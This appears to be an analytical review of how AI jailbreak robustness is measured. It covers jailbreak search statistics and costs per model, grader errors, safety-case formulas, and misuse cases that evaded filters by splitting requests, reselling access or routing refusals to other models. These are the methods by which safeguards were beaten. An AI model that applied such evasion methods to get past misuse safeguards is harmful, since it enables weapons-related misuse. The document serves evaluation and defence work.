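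Timm and colleagues assembled jailbreaks from 67 components, most of which they adapted from public sources. These components can form more than 100 million combinations, called variants. The team tested 1,000 variants chosen at random and 500 chosen by one experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them. A variant counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54 of the 72 goals in a domain (75%). The table shows how many variants were universal in at least one domain.

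| Model | Random search (1,000 variants) | Expert guidance (500 variants) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The red-teamer found about 6 times as many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 as random search did, and about 13 times as many for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer's set of variants was half the size of the random set, so each variant was about 12 times as likely to succeed against Grok and 26 times as likely against Gemini. The red-teamer did not tailor the variants to any particular model, so a more focused effort might have done better.

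Many variants share components, so the count of 385 for Grok 4.5 is not a count of separate weaknesses, and one fix might stop dozens of variants. The counts are better for comparing models than for estimating how much work a developer has left.

Newer models were not always harder to jailbreak. Expert-guided testing found 10 universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

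### Attempt budgets

An attempt budget limits how many times an automated tester may attack a model. A full description should give the number of different attacks the tester tries, the number of requests it tries each attack on, and how often it retries a failed attempt.

Timm and colleagues split their attempts across three stages rather than running all 1,500 variants on all 360 goals against four models, which would have taken 2.16 million attempts.

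| Stage | Goals per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 |
| 3 | 72 | 54 |

The first stage took only 240,000 attempts, and most later attempts went to variants that had already shown some promise. Testing each variant on eight goals and requiring four successes is enough to remove most of the poor ones. If all goals in a domain were equally hard, a variant that works 10% of the time would have about a 1 in 200 chance of passing the first stage, while one that works 75% of the time would have a 97% chance. The low pass mark is sensible because a stricter early test would discard more good variants by chance.

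Repeated attempts matter against deployed models too, as they did when Qi and colleagues reran the attacks on TAR and RepNoise. A developer that reports its model refused 95% of jailbreak attempts should also say how many times the attacker could try, since fifty independent attempts at that rate would give a 92% chance of at least one success. In practice, attempts are seldom independent, since a model that has refused a request once is likely to refuse it again.

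Attackers also risk losing access to a closed model. OpenAI can review, restrict or ban accounts whose activity reaches its thresholds for cyber risk, so an attacker who needs 50,000 attempts may lose access long before finding a jailbreak. A test may not include this risk, because the tester may have permission to continue.

### A grader that misses successes

Three automatic graders scored each reply in FAR.AI's test. One measured how fully the model had complied, another how relevant the reply was, and the third how much of a checklist of harmful content the reply contained. An attempt counted as successful only if all three scores passed their thresholds.

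Timm and colleagues compared this system with human judgments of 600 replies. The system wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. These figures come after a recheck of the 84 replies on which the humans and graders disagreed. Rechecking only disagreements can raise the agreement rate but never lower it, and here it rose from 86% to 89%.

Because some successes are missed, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of the goals to score 75% at these average error rates. One that actually worked 90% of the time would usually score about 69%, so it would not count as universal.

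The problem is greatest in biology, where the graders missed a third of the real successes. If they missed a third for every jailbreak, even one that always worked would score only 67%. The rate must vary, because ten jailbreaks passed the biology test on Grok 4.3. But the graders' misses may partly explain why random search found no universal biological jailbreak for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their testing probably produced more jailbreaks than they counted.

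They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that bypassing a strong model's safeguards does not necessarily make it less capable.

### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's headline figures are an average cost per universal jailbreak of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each average is the total cost of running random search on the model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The averages imply total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

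An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks and would rather pay less for one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first, which is roughly

> price per attempt × attempts per variant × variants tried before one succeeds

They imagined an attacker who tries each variant on 8 requests and confirms the promising ones on about 100. The formula also gives a higher cost when the successful variants are near-duplicates, because an attacker is less likely to come across a cluster of similar jailbreaks than the same number of different ones. The table shows the range across domains. It omits biology for the first two models because random search found nothing there.

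| Model | Average cost per jailbreak found | Cost of the first, with a quick check | Cost of the first, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 | $102–$206 | $719–$954 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 | $307–$581 | $1,900–$6,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the order of the domains can change. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) lists cyber as the cheapest domain for Grok 4.5, at $24. By the second measure, cyber costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four domains in which random search succeeded. A developer deciding which domain to fix first could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test, depending on the measure.

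All of these figures are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They leave out the work of building it, the attacker's time and any banned accounts, so they are not market prices. They may still be too high for a skilled attacker. More than three-quarters of the red-teamer's variants were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, so the first or second one would very likely have worked.

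### What zero successes can show

Random search found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so there is no average to calculate. The test can still show that universal jailbreaks are rare among the kind of variants tested.

Suppose a share p of all possible variants are universal. The chance that n random ones include none of them is

> (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 1,000, the chance of finding nothing is 5% when p is about 0.3%, and lower when p is higher. If all 1,000 attempts fail, testers can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 variants are universal. This is called the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3/n. Ten times as many failed attempts would lower the limit to 0.03%, but no number of failures could bring it to zero.

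Timm and colleagues use this limit to estimate a minimum cost. If 0.3% of variants were universal, an attacker would have to try about 330 on average to find one, which they estimate would cost $14,200. If the true share is lower, the average cost is higher, and if it is zero, this kind of search will never succeed.

The bound is easy to overstate in several ways:

- It is a bound on the *average* cost, and some attackers will be lucky. At a share of 0.3%, someone who tried only 100 variants, for about $4,300, would have a 26% chance of success.
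- A small share of a large pool can be a large number. There are more than 100 million possible variants, and 0.3% of them is at least 300,000.
- The calculation treats the 1,000 variants as independent tests, but they all come from the same 67 components. If a filter recognizes one common component, many variants will fail together, so the search provides less evidence than 1,000 unrelated attacks would.
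- It applies only to someone who searches in this way. A skilled person may choose far better variants or use a method that FAR.AI left out.

The published bound is also the same for every combination of model and domain without a success, although the formula depends on each model's own prices. It seems to be a common limit, so it is no basis for ranking Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol.

FAR.AI claims that costs vary more than a hundredfold, but it compares this bound with the $58 average for Grok 4.5, which is a different measure. When both figures are the estimated cost of a first jailbreak, the gap is still at least 69-fold to 139-fold, depending on the domain.

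### Where random search agrees with an expert

Random search and expert guidance found very different numbers of jailbreaks but nearly the same weak points. For each method, Timm and colleagues ranked the ten combinations of two models (Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and five domains by average success rate. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order.

They conclude that the red-teamer mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed. A developer without expert testers could therefore run a fairly inexpensive random search to decide which domains need attention. But the search's success rate would be a poor guide to what an expert could do. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1.8% of random variants worked, compared with 46% of the expert's.

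The red-teamer used the same 67 components as the random search, which makes their agreement less surprising. A person free to invent a new kind of attack might find different weaknesses. The correlation also comes from only two models, both easy to break. Neither method found a universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so we can't tell from the counts whether the two methods would rank those models' weaknesses similarly.

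### Attacks that adapt to the target

FAR.AI's attack variants are fixed in advance, and the follow-up messages that some include don't depend on the model's replies. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that repeatedly adapt to the target because running them across so many goals and variants would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

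This is a serious limitation for the two models on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models resisted most of the attacks and stopped almost all of those that used fixed methods of disguising a request. Most of the successful attacks were adaptive. The study counted successes on individual requests, so it doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding, but it suggests that FAR.AI tested these models mainly with the kind of attack they handle best.

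GPT-5.5 provides a more direct comparison. Timm and colleagues tested it in the week of June 29 and found no universal jailbreak with either random search or expert guidance. AISI's experts had developed one for cyberattacks in six hours, before OpenAI published the model's system card in April. OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests, which may explain the difference. AISI's experts also weren't limited to FAR.AI's fixed components. Either way, a leaderboard result showing no universal jailbreak is weak evidence that a model would resist experts for long.

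A system can also do well in a test despite having a weak layer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. Yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in its own test. The two tests used different attacks, but the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol probably explain part of its good result. The model's weakness doesn't matter to users as long as the filters work, but it matters to the developer because anyone who gets past them reaches a model that complied with about two in five of OpenAI's test requests.

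### What counts as universal

Soon after Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic did not consider this a real jailbreak. Anthropic later said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, though it expected that someone eventually would. It also accepted that narrower jailbreaks affect every safeguard in the industry. There is no agreed definition of a jailbreak, so people can use the same evidence to argue that a model has or hasn't been broken.

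| Organization | A universal jailbreak must | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | Work on most goals in at least one domain | 75% |
| AISI | Work across a range of malicious requests | No number given |
| Anthropic | Get past safeguards very broadly and unlock many cyber abilities | No number given |

FAR.AI's definition is the easiest to check, but its fixed threshold can exclude jailbreaks that might be more useful to an attacker than those it includes. It counts a jailbreak that works on 80% of chemistry goals and nothing else as universal, but excludes one that works on 70% of the goals in all five domains.

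AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* is less exact about breadth. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works across a range of harmful request categories, which could exclude one that works only in chemistry. But AISI sets a higher standard for the answers. When it times its experts, it looks for jailbreaks whose answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. FAR.AI requires answers to be relevant and detailed but does not test their accuracy. The two organizations' results are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model and domain.

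Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that treats breadth as a matter of degree. It scores a technique on how many different tasks it works for, with a zero if it works on only a single software vulnerability. The other three scores cover how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily others could discover it. The total determines a severity level from 0 to 4, which reviewers can raise but not lower.

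The scale assigns its lowest severity level to any jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, however universal the jailbreak is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have rated as severe, but one that does so today rates zero because every scanner already detects it.

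## From a test result to a claim about risk

After testing a restriction, a developer knows how often its model gave forbidden answers and how long testers took to get them. The public wants to know how much more harm people will do because the model exists. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, call this harmful capability uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools allow. They want researchers to measure it in studies with people and rely less on benchmarks and red-teaming.

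A developer can connect a test result to a claim about risk with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this format from the UK Ministry of Defence. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model cannot do the dangerous thing, which developers hope to ensure through data filtering and unlearning. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could do it and argues that safeguards, such as refusals and filters, will stop people from using that ability.

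### Five premises

To get from a good test result to a lower risk of misuse, a developer needs all of these premises:

1. The restriction held in the tests.
2. The testers were at least as strong as the likely adversary.
3. The restriction covers all real use of the model.
4. The remaining effort deters people, or delays them long enough for the developer to respond.
5. The adversary has no equally useful model to turn to.

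Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, with unrelated doubts about each, should be only about 59% sure of all five.

The main objection to relying on these tests is that a pass means only that the testers found no successful attack, usually on proxy questions. Developers can reply that all security testing has this limit, and that they can state which attacks they tried and keep testing after release. This reply is reasonable for a closed model but much weaker for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall it if later testing finds a successful attack.

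Whether the testers were skilled enough is also hard to judge, because nobody knows who will attack. The usual approach is to specify an adversary and hire testers who are clearly more skilled. In a study of fraud, AISI used three adversary profiles: people without technical skills, technically skilled people, and organized groups. A result for one profile may not apply to another, so the choice of adversary matters as much as the quality of the testers.

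### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through such an argument for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help with some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The adversary has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt means more than two weeks of trying to cause the harm.

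The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get harmful answers from the assistant. Experts write a set of requests representative of those someone would make when trying to cause harm, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of requests answered against time spent.

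Clymer and colleagues try to make the testers stronger than the novices. They would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay them for success, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company. Testers could also attempt the requests in any order, whereas a real novice would need the answers in a useful order.

Banning testers' accounts would slow the test, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Experts adjust that figure to account for illegal methods, which the testers can't use. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the range it tested.

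The next step is to turn effort into expected harm:

> U = aD × ∫ [p_post(t) − p_none(t)] f(t) dt

U is the extra harm per year from releasing the assistant with its safeguards. The integral averages the change in the chance of success over everyone who makes an attempt. (The paper's own equation for the risk with no assistant has the symbol for an assistant without safeguards. This appears to be a misprint, and the formula above corrects it.)

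| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| E(r) | Time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests | Measured by the red team, then extended |
| Time lost to bans | Added to E(r) | Partly measured, partly judged |
| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t, with an assistant that has no safeguards | Judged from tests of the model's abilities |
| Q | Useful requests per day | Judged from the same tests |
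| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t, with no assistant | Judged |
| f(t) | How long people are willing to keep trying | Judged |
| a | Attempts per year | Judged |
| D | Damage from one success | Judged |

The remaining quantity, p_post, is the chance of success with the safeguards in place. It comes from

> p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

A novice makes the same requests in the same order as before, but also has to spend time evading the safeguards. If 300 requests would take 100 days and evading the safeguards adds 60, the novice takes 160 days to reach the chance of success they would otherwise have had after 100.

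Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 attempts a year, each success does $1 billion of damage, and the safeguards double the time needed to make any given amount of progress.

| | No assistant | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success for the 80% who stop after 2 months | 0% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Chance of success for the 20% who stop after 6 months | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
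| Expected successes per year | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.056 |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $280 million | $56 million |

Releasing the assistant without safeguards adds $260 million of expected damage a year, and releasing it with them adds $36 million, so the safeguards remove about 86% of the added harm. That percentage assumes that someone who gets half as far has only a fifth of the chance of success, which no red team can check. If half the progress gave half the chance, the same safeguards would remove only about 54%. The dollar amounts are proportional to a and D. With ten times as many attempts, the added damage with safeguards would be $360 million a year, however carefully the red team had measured E(r).

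Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model. Developers can choose pessimistic values, though too much pessimism risks "crying wolf". The model is probably most useful for finding out which guesses the conclusion depends on, and readers can't see this if a developer publishes only the final figure.

In the paper's own illustration, Clymer and colleagues simulated many novices starting attempts at different times, then released a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. Risk rose gradually because each attempt takes a long time, and it crossed the imaginary developer's limit three months after the jailbreak appeared. The developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month of seeing a problem, so it would act in time.

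Both figures are illustrative. The three-month figure comes from example settings, and Clymer and colleagues describe the one-month figure as arbitrary. They assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, although a famous one might well attract more. They acknowledge that the argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, because the developer would have no time to respond.

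Real developers have begun to make similar arguments. In 2025, Anthropic published one that covered its threat model, safeguards and test results, and ended with a judgement on whether the safeguards were sufficient. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* lists other ways to argue that a release is safe, such as pointing to protections for critical infrastructure that make society more resilient. In the formula, those protections would lower D or the chances of success without changing E(r).

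### Traffic that bypassed the filters

A red team tests the safeguards it faces, but some real traffic may take a route that has none. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed a large gap of this kind. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first deployed models with bioweapon filters in May 2025. Until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Anthropic's models.

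A setting meant only for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of flagged requests. About 50,000 people had access under this setting, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often weakly, and Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

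Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other deliberate red-teaming, which left 62. This is fairly good evidence against widespread, open misuse but weaker evidence against careful misuse, because a search for harmful content can miss requests that look innocent.

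The filters' test results did not apply to traffic that never reached a filter, so the gap does not show that the filters performed badly in tests. The gap lasted about eleven months, compared with three in Clymer and colleagues' illustration. If a developer promises to respond within a month, that month starts only when the developer notices the problem, and here the same setting had turned off the records that might have revealed it.

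Developers can check whether a filter covers every route to a model much more directly than they can predict a clever attack. They can list the routes, send harmless test requests that should trigger the filter along each one, and investigate any that get through. But finding one gap doesn't rule out others. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the likelihood of similar mistakes as the main worry, and would suspect that someone who claimed to have beaten the filters had gone around them. Anthropic changed its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

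Coverage also depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining a filter to allow many more harmless biology requests, after consulting experts about where to draw the boundary. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. A safety case should therefore specify which version of a filter the testers attacked and what it allows.

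### Misuse spread over many requests

Most of the tests described so far grade one request or one conversation at a time. A filter that works the same way can approve every step of a harmful project. Suppose it blocks requests with a danger score above 0.5, and a project consists of 200 requests that each score 0.1. The filter will block none of them, because it doesn't add up the scores or check what the answers could do in combination. Researchers have built a benchmark to measure how well defences catch misuse that is spread over many harmless-looking requests.

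Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case outside biology in which someone used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses while hiding who would receive them. The work consisted of price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, which Anthropic says seemed "individually mundane", and only the whole pattern was suspicious.

The obvious remedy is to look at everything an account has done. This requires the developer to keep records, which reduces users' privacy, and it works only if each person uses one account and doesn't share it. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a single account was reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer's project could be hard to pick out of such a mixed history. A person can also use several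 accounts.

A safety case can allow for some of this. Clymer and colleagues let their red team reword a request or split it into parts, so the team could discover that a filter misses split requests. E(r) would then be low, as it should be.

People also disagree about how many requests a dangerous project needs. Anthropic thinks long-term use of a model probably raises risk more than a single exchange does. thezvi agrees, but argues that one exchange could still help a great deal if a group is stuck on one problem. If so, monitoring a user's history would come too late, and the filter would have to catch that one request.

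### What the biology cases say about intent

In its September report, Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm. Much of their research could have led to treatments or vaccines as well as weapons. In one case, the researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of certain toxins and viral proteins vague in progress reports. That is suspicious, but scientists can have other reasons for secrecy.

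Anthropic's filters responded very differently to the five cases. They blocked all the requests that led to the first investigation. They let through most of the work in the two toxin cases, which Anthropic says was by design because it built the filters to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic concludes that a filter cannot reliably identify intent in such technical subjects, and wants to offer advanced biological abilities only to users it has verified.

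A test of novices would therefore provide little evidence about these cases, since the researchers were not novices. The safety case's focus on novices is still reasonable. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said the main threat from AI is that it lowers the barrier for less-skilled people and states. But a developer also worried about trained scientists needs a second safety case, with expert testers and different estimates of what those scientists could do without AI.

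We also can't estimate a, the number of misuse attempts in a year, from these cases, so for now it remains a judgement. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, and most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found in a 30-day search were ordinary civilian science. Counting all of those efforts as attempts would make the estimate far too high, while counting only people who openly admit to planning harm would probably make it far too low, since a careful person would hide such a plan.

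### Whether a delay of hours matters

AISI's experts have taken six or seven hours to find universal jailbreaks for some well-defended models. A determined group may spend months on a project, and with a universal jailbreak it may face that delay only once. Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours, so a single delay of seven hours adds less than 1%.

Defenders of safeguards reply that novices would take longer than AISI's experts, and that a group may face the delay repeatedly. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block jailbreaks it has discovered. If each jailbreak took seven hours to find and lasted a day, finding a new one would take most of every working day. Each attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice the group and ban it.

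Anthropic's first biology case partly supports both arguments. The company's filter blocked the requests and prompted it to investigate, and in May 2026 it banned a platform that was letting researchers use Claude from countries Anthropic does not serve. The operator regained access within days and was developing the platform again within weeks. The ban did not stop the work, but it delayed the operator and gave Anthropic information that it shared with governments and other AI companies.

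The value of a delay of hours therefore depends mostly on what the developer does with it. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find barely slows a group with months to spare if nobody detects it, but it is a much larger obstacle if the developer usually detects it the same day. Reports of expert hours should include how long the developer took to detect each jailbreak and stop it working. In the model, these figures would show whether E(r) stays fixed or keeps growing as the attacker makes more requests.

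People also disagree about how much AI matters for groups that could succeed without it. Anthropic assumes AI makes little difference to whether well-resourced groups can produce *known* biological or chemical weapons, though it might help them with new ones. thezvi objects that making a task much easier still matters, even for people who could already do it. Clymer and colleagues' formula supports this objection, because a group that needs less time is more likely to finish before it gives up.

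### Other models the adversary could use

The platform in Anthropic's first biology case automatically sent other companies' more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse, so refusing them may have achieved little. Neither Anthropic's figures for its own traffic nor a red-team test of Claude alone could show how useful those models' answers were.

A restriction that doesn't stop someone can still help if it leaves them with less capable models. In one case, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they provided mostly clerical help, much less than its best models could have given. Anthropic is judging its own safeguards here, but its account is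 plausible. The benefit lasts only while the weaker models remain much less useful than the stronger ones.

Developers can easily confuse two claims that both depend on what other models are available. One is that a restriction lowers the total risk of misuse, which is false if everyone it stops gets equal help from another model. The other is that releasing this model adds little risk, which can be true because other models already offer the same help, even if the new model has no restriction.

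If every developer makes only the second claim, each can truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk, even while the total risk stays high. In the formula, p_none describes a world without any AI assistants for the first claim, and a world in which people can use other developers' assistants for the second. Anthropic's August report considers both its models' absolute risk and the risk they add given that other developers exist, and thezvi praises it for doing so. Other developers should do the same and name the models they used for comparison, so that they can update the estimate when a more capable open-weight model comes out.
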